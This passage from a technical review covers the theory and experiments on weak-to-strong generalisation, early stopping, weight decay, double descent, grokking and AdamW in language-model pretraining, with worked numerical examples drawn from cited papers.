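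The argument is geometric. Treat each predictor as a vector whose squared length is its average squared prediction, so that L_T and L_S are squared distances from f*. Shrinkage optimality places the student inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero to f_T. For the least-squares teacher above, the squared length of f_T is 1 − L_T. The centre of the ball is therefore at a squared distance of (1 + 3L_T)/4 from the truth, and its radius is half of √(1 − L_T). The student can be no closer to the truth than the nearest point of the ball:

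L_S ≥ (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))² / 4 ≥ (3/4)·L_T²

The bound holds for every teacher that is shrinkage-optimal for the true rule. It allows a student error as low as about 0.009 when the teacher's error is 0.1, but no lower than 0.65 when the teacher's error is 0.9. In the second case, the student can recover at most 28% of the gap, even if its ceiling is perfect. Early stopping can help a student improve on a good teacher, but it cannot produce an accurate student from a teacher that is barely better than predicting zero.

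Better features do not remove the limit. If a student's only feature is the true rule, least squares on the teacher's labels gives that feature a coefficient of 1 − L_T, where L_T is the teacher's error, because that is how much of the true rule the labels contain. The student's error is then exactly L_T². A chain of students, each learning from the one before, still has an error of at least (1 − √(1 − L_T))², which is 0.47 when the teacher's error is 0.9.

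### True rules with several parts

The gap between the exponent of 1.49 and the limit of 2 raised the question of whether ReLU networks can reach the limit. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that they can, under an assumption described below. They describe the narrow teacher as a ridge regression with an effective penalty ν, which solves

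sum of s_i/(s_i + ν) = number of teacher units

Let θ_i² be the fraction of the true rule's average square that lies in direction i. The teacher's error is then the sum of θ_i²·ν/(s_i + ν), and the student's squared bias at time t is

sum of θ_i²·((ν + s_i·exp(−s_i·t))/(s_i + ν))²

The student's variance is the teacher's variance,

V = sum of θ_i²·ν·s_i/(s_i + ν)²

multiplied by a weighted average of (1 − exp(−s_i·t))², with weights proportional to s_i/(s_i + ν)². Variance here means scatter over the random draw of the teacher's features. The sum of squared bias and variance starts at 1, ends at L_T and can be much lower in between.

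The quadratic limit holds because the bias is at least the sum of θ_i²·(ν/(s_i + ν))², and an average of squares is at least the square of the average. L_S is therefore at least L_T², with a constant of exactly one. A student can reduce a teacher error of 0.1 to 0.01 at best, and one of 0.9 to 0.81 at best. This bound is stricter than the general one because it covers only very wide students whose features come from the same distribution as the teacher's.

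When inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and the true rule is a pure polynomial pattern of one degree k, a ReLU teacher with d^a units, where a > k, has an error of order d^(−(a − k)). The lowest student error is of the order of the teacher's error squared. These theorems are about formulas for the errors, and Oliveira and Paquette assume without proof that the errors of actual ReLU networks approach those formulas as d grows. The assumption combines Gaussian universality, which Medvedev and colleagues also relied on, with the accuracy of the random-matrix approximation. Simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

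When the true rule has parts of different degrees, no single stopping time may suit them all. Suppose the rule is mostly of degree two, with a small degree-four part whose average square is of order d^(−5), and the teacher has d^5 units. If the student stops early, it misses the degree-four part. If it trains long enough to learn that part, it also copies the teacher's degree-four errors about the rest of the rule. Oliveira and Paquette prove that in this case the teacher's error L_T is of order d^(−3) and the best student error is of order d^(−5), or L_T^(5/3). This is a large gain, but not a quadratic one. With d = 10, ignoring constants, the student's error is 0.00001, while the quadratic limit is 0.000001.

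In a harder case, the teacher has only d³ units and the degree-four part is of order 1/d. The teacher is too narrow to represent that part, so its labels contain almost none of it. No stopping time then improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor, because early stopping can remove errors the teacher added to the true rule but can't recover the missing part.

### Ridge penalties and teachers that fitted noise

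The teachers so far had unlimited true labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher that fits a limited number of noisy labels. The teacher and student are both ridge regressions on the same isotropic inputs, and the true parameter vector w* has length 1. As in the earlier section on linear regression, the teacher's best penalty is σ²γ, where γ is its number of parameters per training example.

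This value's role is clearest when the student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs. The student's parameter vector is then w_T/(1 + λ_S), where w_T is the teacher's vector and λ_S the student's penalty, so the student can only shrink the teacher's vector. Shrinking helps exactly when the squared length of w_T is larger than its inner product with w*. In the formulas of Moniri and Hassani, the difference between these two quantities is a positive number times (σ²γ minus the teacher's penalty). The student can therefore gain if and only if the teacher's penalty is below its optimum.

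When the number of teacher-labelled inputs is limited, the result depends on whether the student is overparameterised. If it is underparameterised, then as before, some positive student penalty gives a gain for every teacher penalty below the optimum. An overparameterised student keeps its parameters at zero in the directions its inputs do not span, so it loses part of the true rule whatever its penalty. For a gain, the benefit of the noise it removes must outweigh this loss, which requires the teacher's penalty to be below the optimum by more than a certain margin.

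One of their simulated settings has 500 parameters, a noise variance of 4 and a teacher with 2,000 examples, so the best teacher penalty is 1. At a penalty of 0.2, their formulas give the teacher an excess risk of 0.81. A student with unlimited inputs can lower this to 0.55, close to the 0.53 of a well-tuned teacher. A student with 416 inputs reaches only about 0.70, and it gains nothing unless the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33. (The condition printed for this case in the May 2025 version of the paper has sign errors. The threshold of 0.33 follows from the paper's own formula for the difference between the two errors.)

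A student trained with a different kind of penalty can outperform even a well-tuned teacher. Moniri and Hassani penalise the student's movement less along one chosen direction, whose correlation with w* is ζ. This lowers the student's error by ζ² times a quantity that is never negative. In simulations where the teacher used its best penalty, the student outperformed it when ζ was large but never when ζ was small. Moniri and Hassani interpret the chosen direction as something the student learned in pretraining. The method requires prior knowledge of the task, since a direction uncorrelated with w* brings no benefit.

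If a teacher's penalty is below the optimum, scaling its predictions down would bring them closer to the true rule, so the teacher is also not shrinkage-optimal for that rule. The ordinary ridge student therefore gains only from teachers to which the quadratic limit does not apply. When the teacher has fitted noise, the student's error can be far below L_T².

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a student's error can fall below its teacher's. It uses the power-law problems from the earlier section, in which variances fall like i^(−a) and r measures how far the signal concentrates in strong directions. No student can improve on the rate of well-tuned ridge regression on the true labels, but a student can match it even when its teacher's error does not fall at all as the number of true labels,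 n, grows. For example, when a = 2 and r = 0.5, this rate is n^(−2/3). With n = 1,000,000, a teacher with almost no penalty and enough features fits about a million directions, and its error from noise stays roughly constant as n grows. A student that learns only the strongest 100 or so directions from this teacher has an error of about 0.0001, ignoring constants. To reach that error, the student needs at least on the order of a million teacher-labelled inputs.

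In this example, the student learns fewer directions than the teacher, and the teacher could have done equally well with a better penalty, so the student is not stronger in any ordinary sense. Wu, Chen and colleagues find that with unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, the student can improve the rate only if it has fewer features than the teacher. A second mechanism needs a student wider than the teacher. It reduces the teacher's bias instead of its variance and can work with noise-free labels, but only if r is above 0.5 and the widths, penalties and sample sizes fall within a restricted range.

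The rates come from approximate formulas for the two errors. The proof of their accuracy assumes well-behaved features and, for the student, covers only some regimes. In simulations with 20,000-dimensional features, the formulas and the rates matched the measured errors well.

### When the number of labels does the regularising

A student can also outperform its teacher without a penalty or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that both use minimum-norm linear regression on the same p features, with the student trained on m inputs labelled by the teacher. If m is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student's parameter vector is the projection of the teacher's vector onto the span of the m inputs, so the student loses the rest of the teacher's vector.

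For isotropic inputs, a short calculation shows what this projection does. The student keeps a random fraction q = m/p of the directions. In those it has the teacher's error, and in the others it predicts zero and misses the true rule. With a true vector of length 1, the expected excess risk is

L_S = q·L_T + (1 − q)

This is smaller than L_T only if L_T is above 1, meaning that the teacher is worse than predicting zero. The ridgeless teacher with 1.1 parameters per example in the earlier table had a risk of 2.59, and a student that keeps half the directions lowers this to about 1.80, which is still worse than predicting zero. With two parameters per example, the teacher's risk was 0.75, and the same student raises it to about 0.88. Zeinalpour and Najafi's statement that isotropic inputs allow no gain without a penalty is correct for any teacher at least as good as predicting zero.

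The result changes when some directions have much more variance than others. An exact fit to a few examples then keeps most of the teacher's vector in the high-variance directions and little of it in the low-variance ones, for the same reason that low-variance directions act as a built-in ridge penalty in benign overfitting. Suppose the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−2) and there are very many parameters. With 100 labelled inputs, the standard approximation is that the student keeps about 98% of the teacher's component in the tenth direction, 29% in the hundredth and 0.4% in the thousandth. This projection improves the predictions if the true rule depends mainly on the high-variance directions and the teacher's noise is mainly in the low-variance ones.

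Zeinalpour and Najafi work out when the student outperforms the teacher, for variances i^(−a), an overparameterised teacher trained on noisy labels, and true parameters of equal typical size in every direction. When m, the number of student examples, grows in proportion to p and stays below it, the student always gains for a between 1 and 2. For a between 2 and about 2.41, m must also exceed a critical fraction of p, because a smaller sample loses too much of the true rule. If m instead stays fixed as p grows, no value of m gives a gain when a is between 2 and 2.5 and there is little noise. With more noise, the values of m that give a gain can form two separate ranges.

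In all these cases the gain disappears once m reaches p, so collecting more teacher labels eventually hurts the student. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more random features than the teacher. The number of labelled inputs or the number of student features, whichever is smaller, then determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out.

### Students with better features or a better start

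The remaining explanations give the student an advantage over the teacher. According to Moniri and Hassani, Dong and colleagues study linear models whose error is almost entirely variance, and find a gain when the student's features have a lower intrinsic dimension than the teacher's. If the student's features can represent the true rule, the student keeps that rule with unlimited labels and reproduces the teacher's errors only in the directions the two models share. The quadratic limit does not apply because a teacher with little bias and some variance is not shrinkage-optimal.

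Wu and Sahai study classification with minimum-norm models, where the student's features suit the task better than the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette report that Wu and Sahai find a transition from random guessing to perfect generalisation. This is compatible with the quadratic limit, which concerns squared error. For example, the least-squares teacher with an error of 0.9 predicts f_T = 0.1·f* + r. If the scores are normally distributed, the sign of f_T is wrong in about 40% of cases. A student that removed the spurious part r would predict 0.1·f*. Its squared error would be 0.81, but its sign would always be correct, because multiplying f* by 0.1 doesn't change the sign.

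Oh and colleagues train a nonlinear convolutional student, which learns its own features, with a linear convolutional teacher. They also find that early stopping helps the student when data are abundant. The proof of the quadratic limit covers students that start from zero and have fixed features, so it does not establish whether the limit applies to a student that learns its features.

Medvedev and colleagues point out that their limit does not hold for a student that starts from pretrained weights, or for one that is penalised for moving away from those weights. The first exception is the most important in practice. Training then moves the student from its initial predictions towards the teacher's, with no shrinkage towards zero. If the pretrained model is already better than the teacher, a student stopped at time zero beats the teacher without learning anything. A fair test therefore has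 to compare the trained student with both the teacher and its own starting point.

The student can also end up better than both the teacher and its own pretrained starting point. Suppose the true rule has two equally important parts, and in the student's features the first has an eigenvalue of 1 and the second 0.01. The teacher has learned only the first part and the pretrained student only the second, so each has an error of 0.5. By t = 10 the student has learned the first part almost completely and still has 90% of the second, so its error is about 0.005. A student that started from zero could not get below 0.19 with this teacher, whatever its features. But by t = 1,000 the pretrained student has lost the second part, and its error is back at 0.5.

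Moniri and Hassani prove a version of this for two-layer networks that update their first layer. The true rule is the sum of an easy function of one input direction and a hard function of another. After one gradient step on true labels, the teacher's weights align with the easy direction but not with the hard one. The student's pretrained weights already align with the hard direction, and after one step on the teacher's labels they align with both. The theorem covers only this single step and does not bound test error. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

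## Controlled experiments on small networks

The theorems on neural networks assume very wide networks, very small steps or special kinds of data. Experiments on small networks need none of these assumptions, and training takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it many times, changing only the weight decay, the stopping time or the initial weights. Most of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2023, and many use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes.

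### Memorising random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random class and left the images, the networks and the training settings unchanged. On CIFAR-10, their small Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels.

These runs had no weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues added it, Inception and two fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly. Only AlexNet, an older convolutional design, failed to converge. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without weight decay and 87.8% with it.

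The next table gives test accuracy on the true labels, without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

| Data and network | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 85.75% | 86.03% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 76.07% | 77.36% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 53.35% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 59.80% | 67.18% |

Weight decay at ordinary strength therefore does not stop most networks from memorising, and networks also generalise fairly well without it. Sterkenburg and colleagues still interpreted the experiment this way in 2026. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had reported similar evidence earlier. With 5% of the labels randomised, test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed for zero training error, and tuned weight decay reduced it only slightly.

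Weight decay still raised accuracy on ImageNet by more than seven points. A ridge penalty close to zero lets an overparameterised linear model fit any labels almost exactly, but it determines which of the many fits the model reaches. Experiments with random labels test which functions a network can represent, and a penalty can matter for real labels without ruling out any of those functions. Zhang and colleagues also only switched weight decay on and off. A stronger setting might well have prevented the other networks from memorising the labels, as weight decay did in AlexNet.

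Zhang and colleagues also recorded the best test accuracy during each ImageNet run. Without weight decay it was 63.16%, 3.4 points above the final value. With weight decay it was 72.57%, so weight decay and early stopping together added 12.8 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. These figures are slightly inflated because the stopping point was chosen using the test set. On CIFAR-10, they saw no gain from early stopping.

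### Noisy labels and double descent over training time

Early stopping matters more when some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues randomised different fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that networks eventually fitted all the labels at every noise level. The final test error rose steadily with the fraction of random labels.

Stopping earlier helps if a network fits the correct labels before the wrong ones. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) say in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* that networks often do this. They credit part of the explanation to Li and colleagues, whose theorem on clustered inputs appeared earlier. As in the linear example given with that theorem, gradient descent first learns the strong directions, which similar images share.

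This suggests that test error falls and then rises. Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) found that it can then fall again. Heckel and Yilmaz reproduced this double descent over training time on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, using a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, a deeper standard network.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that longer training makes a model effectively more complex, so that the curve of test error over training time resembles double descent in model size. But as model size increases, variance rises and then falls, whereas Heckel and Yilmaz found that the variance of a convolutional network kept rising throughout training. They propose that the curve is a sum of several U-shaped curves, one for each part of the model, with minima at different times.

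The formulas for least squares show how this works. Suppose there are two directions with eigenvalues s of 1 and 0.001, each contributing 1 to the prediction error before training, and that the noise σ²/n is 0.5. The error in each direction at time t is

exp(−2st) + 0.5·(1 − exp(−st))²

| Training time t | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
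| 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The total error rises after t = 1.1 because the model is fitting noise in the strong direction and has barely begun to learn the weak one. Stopping at the first rise in validation error would therefore give an error of 1.33 and miss the later minimum of 0.83.

If the step size in the weak direction were 1,000 times larger, both minima would fall at t = 1.1, where the total error would be 0.67. Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same remedy on networks. In the five-layer network, the gradients at initialisation indicated that the last layer learns much faster than the convolutional layers. A smaller step size for the last layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. Smaller steps in the later half of ResNet-18's layers also removed the double descent.

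This is good evidence for their explanation because it comes from an intervention, though changing the step sizes could also have helped in other ways. Their theorem for networks is much weaker, because it gives only an upper bound on the error and covers only two-layer networks whose width is at least on the order of n^10, where n is the number of examples.

Later experiments partly support the explanation. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) removed the weakest principal components from the noisy CIFAR-10 images and found that double descent over time disappeared when 100 or fewer components remained. It also did not occur below a critical level of label noise. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), only convolutional networks wide enough to interpolate showed the effect within 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Heckel and Yilmaz had argued that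 underparameterised models can show it too. Their calculation establishes this for linear regression, but the narrow networks in the 2022 experiment did not show it.

It is safest to train well past the first rise, save the parameters regularly and keep the version with the lowest validation error. Prechelt found that slower stopping criteria gave slightly lower test error, which is consistent with this advice. Training this way takes longer, and there is no way to tell from the curve whether a second descent is coming.

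### Double descent over penalty strength

The total error of ridge regression on the same two directions also has two minima as λ falls. The error is 1.33 at λ = 0.5, rises to 1.42 at λ = 0.05, falls to 0.83 at λ = 0.0005 and ends at 1.00 with no penalty.

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, found the same shape in networks trained to convergence at many penalty strengths. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the five-layer network reached about the same low test error at two very different strengths, one typical in practice and one much larger. Early stopping without a penalty also gave a curve with two minima, but one had a lower test error than the other. A search over a narrow range of weight-decay values can therefore settle on the wrong minimum, just as an early stopping rule can.

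Early stopping and weight decay differed even more in a two-layer ReLU network trained on simulated linear data. Test error showed double descent as the penalty varied but had no second descent over training time. The kernel approximation could not explain this difference because, as Yilmaz and Heckel show, the weights move too far for it to hold unless the penalty is too weak to matter.

Combining weight decay and early stopping on the five-layer network gave much lower test error than using either alone. Weight decay removed the double descent over training time, and early stopping removed the double descent over penalty strength. In linear regression with a spherical prior, however, no combination of the two beats a well-tuned ridge penalty. That theorem is therefore a poor guide to whether combining them will help a network.

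Yilmaz and Heckel also found a weaker double descent over penalty strength on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, without adding label noise. The original labels may already be noisy, however. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* excluded CIFAR-100 from its experiments because the original labels are much more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10.

### How far networks move from their initial weights

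The kernel theorems suggest that training keeps a wide network close to its starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured how far networks with four hidden layers moved from their starting points when trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a fair comparison on MNIST, they trained every network until it scored the correct class above all others by a margin of 10 on at least 99% of the training examples.

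The distance from initialisation stayed roughly constant or fell as the networks became wider, whereas the distance from zero grows like the square root of the width. Test error does not get worse with width either, which favours distance from initialisation as a measure of complexity. This distance was also larger when more of the labels were wrong, especially with many examples. That agrees with the theorem that fitting wrong labels requires the weights to move farther from initialisation.

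Distance also grew with the number of training examples m, typically like m^0.25 to m^0.4 when the labels were clean. In a second paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter examined how this growth affects generalisation bounds. They trained networks 1,024 units wide on MNIST with SGD, one example at a time. The distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Test error fell like m^(−0.43), but two published bounds that depend on distance and on the size of the weight matrices grew at least as fast as m^0.68.

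With ten times as much data, test error in this experiment fell by 63%, while the bounds became almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The distance between two networks trained from the same initialisation on different samples also grew, so using it in place of the distance from initialisation did not help.

Linear regression shows why moving farther from the starting parameters need not mean overfitting. With isotropic inputs and no noise, gradient descent on m examples with p parameters recovers a fraction m/p of the squared distance from the start to the true parameters, which reduces the excess risk to 1 − m/p of its initial value. With 10,000 parameters, going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples doubles the distance travelled and lowers the excess risk from 90% to 60% of its initial value. The model moves farther because more data gives it more to learn. Distance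 is therefore a poor guide for comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, though it is useful when the training data are the same.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a stronger negative result for three simplified models, one of them linear. In these models, a bound that must hold for a whole set of classifiers at once guarantees almost nothing, even when the set contains only classifiers that gradient descent finds and all of them have tiny test errors. They note that such bounds might still work for training with weight decay. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) still lists as open questions why training limits the distance and whether this limit is enough to explain low test error.

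### Grokking and the cost of stopping early

In grokking, unlike in the experiments so far, stopping at the right time can prevent a good solution. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the 9,312 possible equations for training. The network had about 400,000 parameters, excluding the embeddings. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

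The validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again, so any ordinary stopping rule would have kept a network that had only memorised the training data. Power and colleagues saw such long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest size that allowed generalisation. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together.

That run used no weight decay, so grokking does not require it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) had concluded from experiments on one-layer transformers that regularisation was necessary. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking without weight decay as slower and often much harder to produce. When Power and colleagues compared training methods on products of permutations, training with weight decay needed less than half as much data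 as most alternatives to generalise within 100,000 steps. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, though less than decay towards zero.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, varying one setting at a time. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.002, the network fitted its training data within a million steps but generalised only after about ten times as many. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed generalisation. Without decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually. Decay above a fairly small threshold made training accuracy collapse.

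Later experiments show the same pattern. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), raising the weight decay coefficient to 2.0 shortened the delay. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), a coefficient of 0.01 prevented both memorising and generalising in all four tasks, and the main experiments used 0.001 instead. The coefficients differ partly because their effect depends on the optimiser and the step size. Power and colleagues used AdamW with a coefficient of 1 and a step size of 0.001, which removes 0.1% of each weight per step. In Lyu and colleagues' two-layer network, decay removed 0.00002% per step. The time scales of decay are therefore 1,000 and 5 million steps respectively.

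Lyu and colleagues explain the delay with a theorem for smooth homogeneous networks. The initial weights are α times a fixed vector, chosen so that the network's output starts at zero. For large α, the network begins in the kernel regime. Decay meanwhile shrinks the weights roughly like α·exp(−λ_wd·t), so they reach ordinary size at about

t = (log α)/λ_wd

Until shortly before this time, the network classifies like a maximum-margin model in its initial features. Shortly after, it has approached a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem for the whole network. The transition is sharp relative to the waiting time only in the limit of large α. With α = 100, the weights have already shrunk to ten times their ordinary size halfway through the wait. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks because they are not smooth.

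A matrix-completion experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives a rough check on the formula. They trained on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with α = 10, a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1. The formula predicts a transition at about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, and the error on the other entries fell sharply after about a million steps.

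The transition can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks with large initial weights and weak decay on two problems. In the first, the true rule used 3 of 100,000 inputs and there were 256 examples. Test accuracy was poor at first and reached 100% after the transition, because the late solution is sparse, so early stopping would have prevented the improvement. In the second, there were 32 examples and the true rule separated the classes by a wide ℓ2 margin. Test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, a drop that Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking and that early stopping would have avoided.

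These experiments show that early stopping and weight decay are equivalent only under narrow conditions. Even in linear models, the equivalence holds only if training starts near zero. The large initial weights used to produce grokking violate this condition, as they do in the linear regression of Xu and colleagues. No stopping time before the transition gives the solution that weight decay eventually reaches.

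Power and colleagues found that weight decay towards the initial weights improved generalisation on tasks where stopping soon after the network had fitted its training data would have left its accuracy close to chance. Such decay is the penalty most similar to early stopping. The correspondence found in linear models may therefore also fail when features change during training, even with this penalty. This evidence is indirect, because they used an adaptive optimiser and did not match penalties to stopping times.

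Grokking on ordinary data seems to need unusual settings. According to Lyu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced it on MNIST and on film reviews by combining large initial weights with weak weight decay. Grokking is a reason to doubt that early stopping and weight decay are equivalent, but it does not justify training every network a thousand times longer.

### When weight decay matters

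If weight decay worked only by changing the minimum of the objective, it would have to be on at the end of training to help. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested this by switching it on and off at different times during training. Their main network was ResNet-18, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using SGD with momentum. The weight decay coefficient was 0.0005, and the step size started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch.

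Golatkar and colleagues found that removing weight decay after 100 epochs left the test error at around 5%, the same as with decay throughout. Starting decay at epoch 50 and keeping it on gave about 7%. The weights changed noticeably after each switch, so the network was not stuck. The patterns were similar on CIFAR-100, with a second architecture and with a step size that fell in stages. They conclude that weight decay acts during an early critical period.

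Another possible explanation is that removing decay at epoch 100 removed it from only the last 5% of total training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes. The step size fell so quickly that 78% of this total had passed by epoch 50. The next table makes the same comparison for runs with decay during a single window of 50 epochs.

| Epochs with weight decay | Share of training time | Gain in test accuracy |
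|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 78% | 1.92 points |
| 25–75 | 37% | 1.39 points |
| 50–100 | 17% | 0.24 points |

The gains follow the share of training time fairly closely, though not in proportion. Total exposure to decay probably doesn't fully explain them, because starting decay at epoch 50 helped little even though the remaining steps were enough for decay alone to shrink the weights about fourfold. A constant step size would separate the two explanations, but Golatkar and colleagues tried this and found the results inconclusive because the networks trained poorly. The safer conclusion is that weight decay matters most while steps are large, which in these runs was early in training.

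Golatkar and colleagues contrast this with linear regression, where they say early training is irrelevant. That is true when the loss has a single minimum, but not for an overparameterised model. In the two-parameter example, suppose training starts from (2, −1) with λ_wd = 0.01 and weight decay stops at time 69. By then it has removed half of the starting vector, and the parameters settle at (2, 1.5). Linear theory therefore predicts that early decay has a lasting effect. The failure of late decay is surprising, because in the linear model the same amount of decay would remove the same share of the starting vector at any time.

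The runs are also evidence against weight length as an explanation of test error. The network with decay only in epochs 0–50 ended with longer weights than the one with decay only in epochs 25–75, but had higher test accuracy. One possible reason is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network so that the length of many weight vectors no longer affects its output. Shorter weights then mainly make each training step larger relative to the weights. Batch normalisation cannot be the only explanation, since Golatkar and colleagues found much the same timing effect without it. D'Angelo and colleagues later argued more broadly that weight decay works mainly by changing the course of training.

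## Weight-decay sweeps in language-model pretraining

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, using cross-entropy loss. Most models train on most of this text only once, so each batch is new to the model and the training loss is close to the loss on held-out text. D’Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found almost no gap between the two losses even in models trained without weight decay. Models are commonly trained on 20 tokens per parameter, an aspect ratio of 0.05, so by this count they are not overparameterised.

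Weight decay therefore has little overfitting to prevent, but it is still a standard part of pretraining, and changing its coefficient changes the final loss.

### The AdamW update

For each weight, the Adam optimiser keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It divides m by √v, so weights with very different gradients move by similar amounts. AdamW adds weight decay as a separate term:

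w ← (1 − ηλ_wd)w − ηu, with u = m/(√v + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Under Adam, adding a squared penalty to the loss shrinks weights with small gradients more than weights with large ones, whereas AdamW shrinks all weights by the same fraction. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λw to the gradient, and Adam divides this term by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.001. The penalty then pulls the first weight towards zero by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a hundred times as much.

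Loshchilov and Hutter (2019) recommended AdamW for this reason, but the difference may matter less in pretraining than elsewhere. D'Angelo and colleagues found that an ordinary squared penalty also produced the lower training loss they saw with AdamW. They saw a similar improvement with SGD with momentum, which does not rescale gradients.

### How decay sets the relative size of each step

With normalisation layers, such as the batch normalisation mentioned earlier, only the direction of many weight vectors affects the output, so a step of a given length has more effect when the weights are short. Van Laarhoven (2017) argued that weight decay affects such networks mainly through this effective step size. Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so the effective step size is proportional to

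η/‖w‖

Without decay, the weights tend to grow during training and the effective step size shrinks. With decay, the two forces reach a balance. The loss does not change when w gets longer, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. If successive updates are also roughly independent, each step adds η²‖u‖² to the squared length of w, and decay removes about 2ηλ_wd‖w‖². The two are equal when

η‖u‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ_wd)

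With η = 3·10⁻⁴ and λ_wd = 0.1, each step is about 0.8% of the length of the weight vector. Quadrupling either η or λ_wd doubles this percentage. Momentum makes successive updates similar, which changes the constant in the formula. The formula gives the same percentage for every layer, which fits the finding of Kosson and colleagues (2023) that decay balances the rate at which different layers rotate.

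The output of a transformer depends somewhat on the norm of its weights, so this argument is only approximate for language models. D'Angelo and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on web text. Decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 both gave a lower final training loss than no decay. They then trained without decay but adjusted the step size throughout the run to keep η/‖w‖ the same as in a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout. In these models, decay therefore affected the loss by changing the effective step size.

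This also explains why the loss with decay is higher for much of the run and becomes lower only near the end. Larger effective steps make faster progress but add more noise, which hides the progress until the step size falls. When D'Angelo and colleagues continued training from intermediate points with a tiny step size, the run with the higher loss at that point could end with the lower one.

The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. Most language models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. The matched runs without decay diverged midway in this format. In a separate test with longer text passages and a step size of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while decay kept training stable. Reducing the step size also prevented divergence but slowed training.

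D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. Their language-model experiments support this for text that a model sees only once. They did not test repeated text, where the evidence below suggests that it can be useful as an explicit regulariser.

### The weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024) describe the same update in another way. The AdamW rule is algebraically identical to

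w ← (1 − ηλ_wd)w + ηλ_wd·(−u/λ_wd)

This is the formula for an exponential moving average. The current weights are an average of past updates, each multiplied by −1/λ_wd, and recent updates count for more than old ones. The memory of the average is

1/(ηλ_wd) steps

An update of that age has about 37% of the influence of the newest one. With η = 3·10⁻⁴ and λ_wd = 0.1, the memory is about 33,000 steps. After 100,000 steps at a constant rate, the fraction of the initial weights that remains is

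(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.05

The same factor appeared in the linear model as exp(−λ_wd·t), and here t = 30 if the step size is constant. Most real runs reduce the step size during training. If it falls linearly to zero, t is 15, and about 22% of the initial weights remain with λ_wd = 0.1. With λ_wd = 1, less than a millionth remains under either schedule.

Weight decay in pretraining therefore erases the influence of the initial weights and, in a long training run, of the early updates as well. Early stopping and a penalty anchored at the initial weights instead keep the parameters near their starting point. Losing the influence of the initial weights does little harm here because they are random, like the uninformative starting values in the linear regression of Xu and colleagues.

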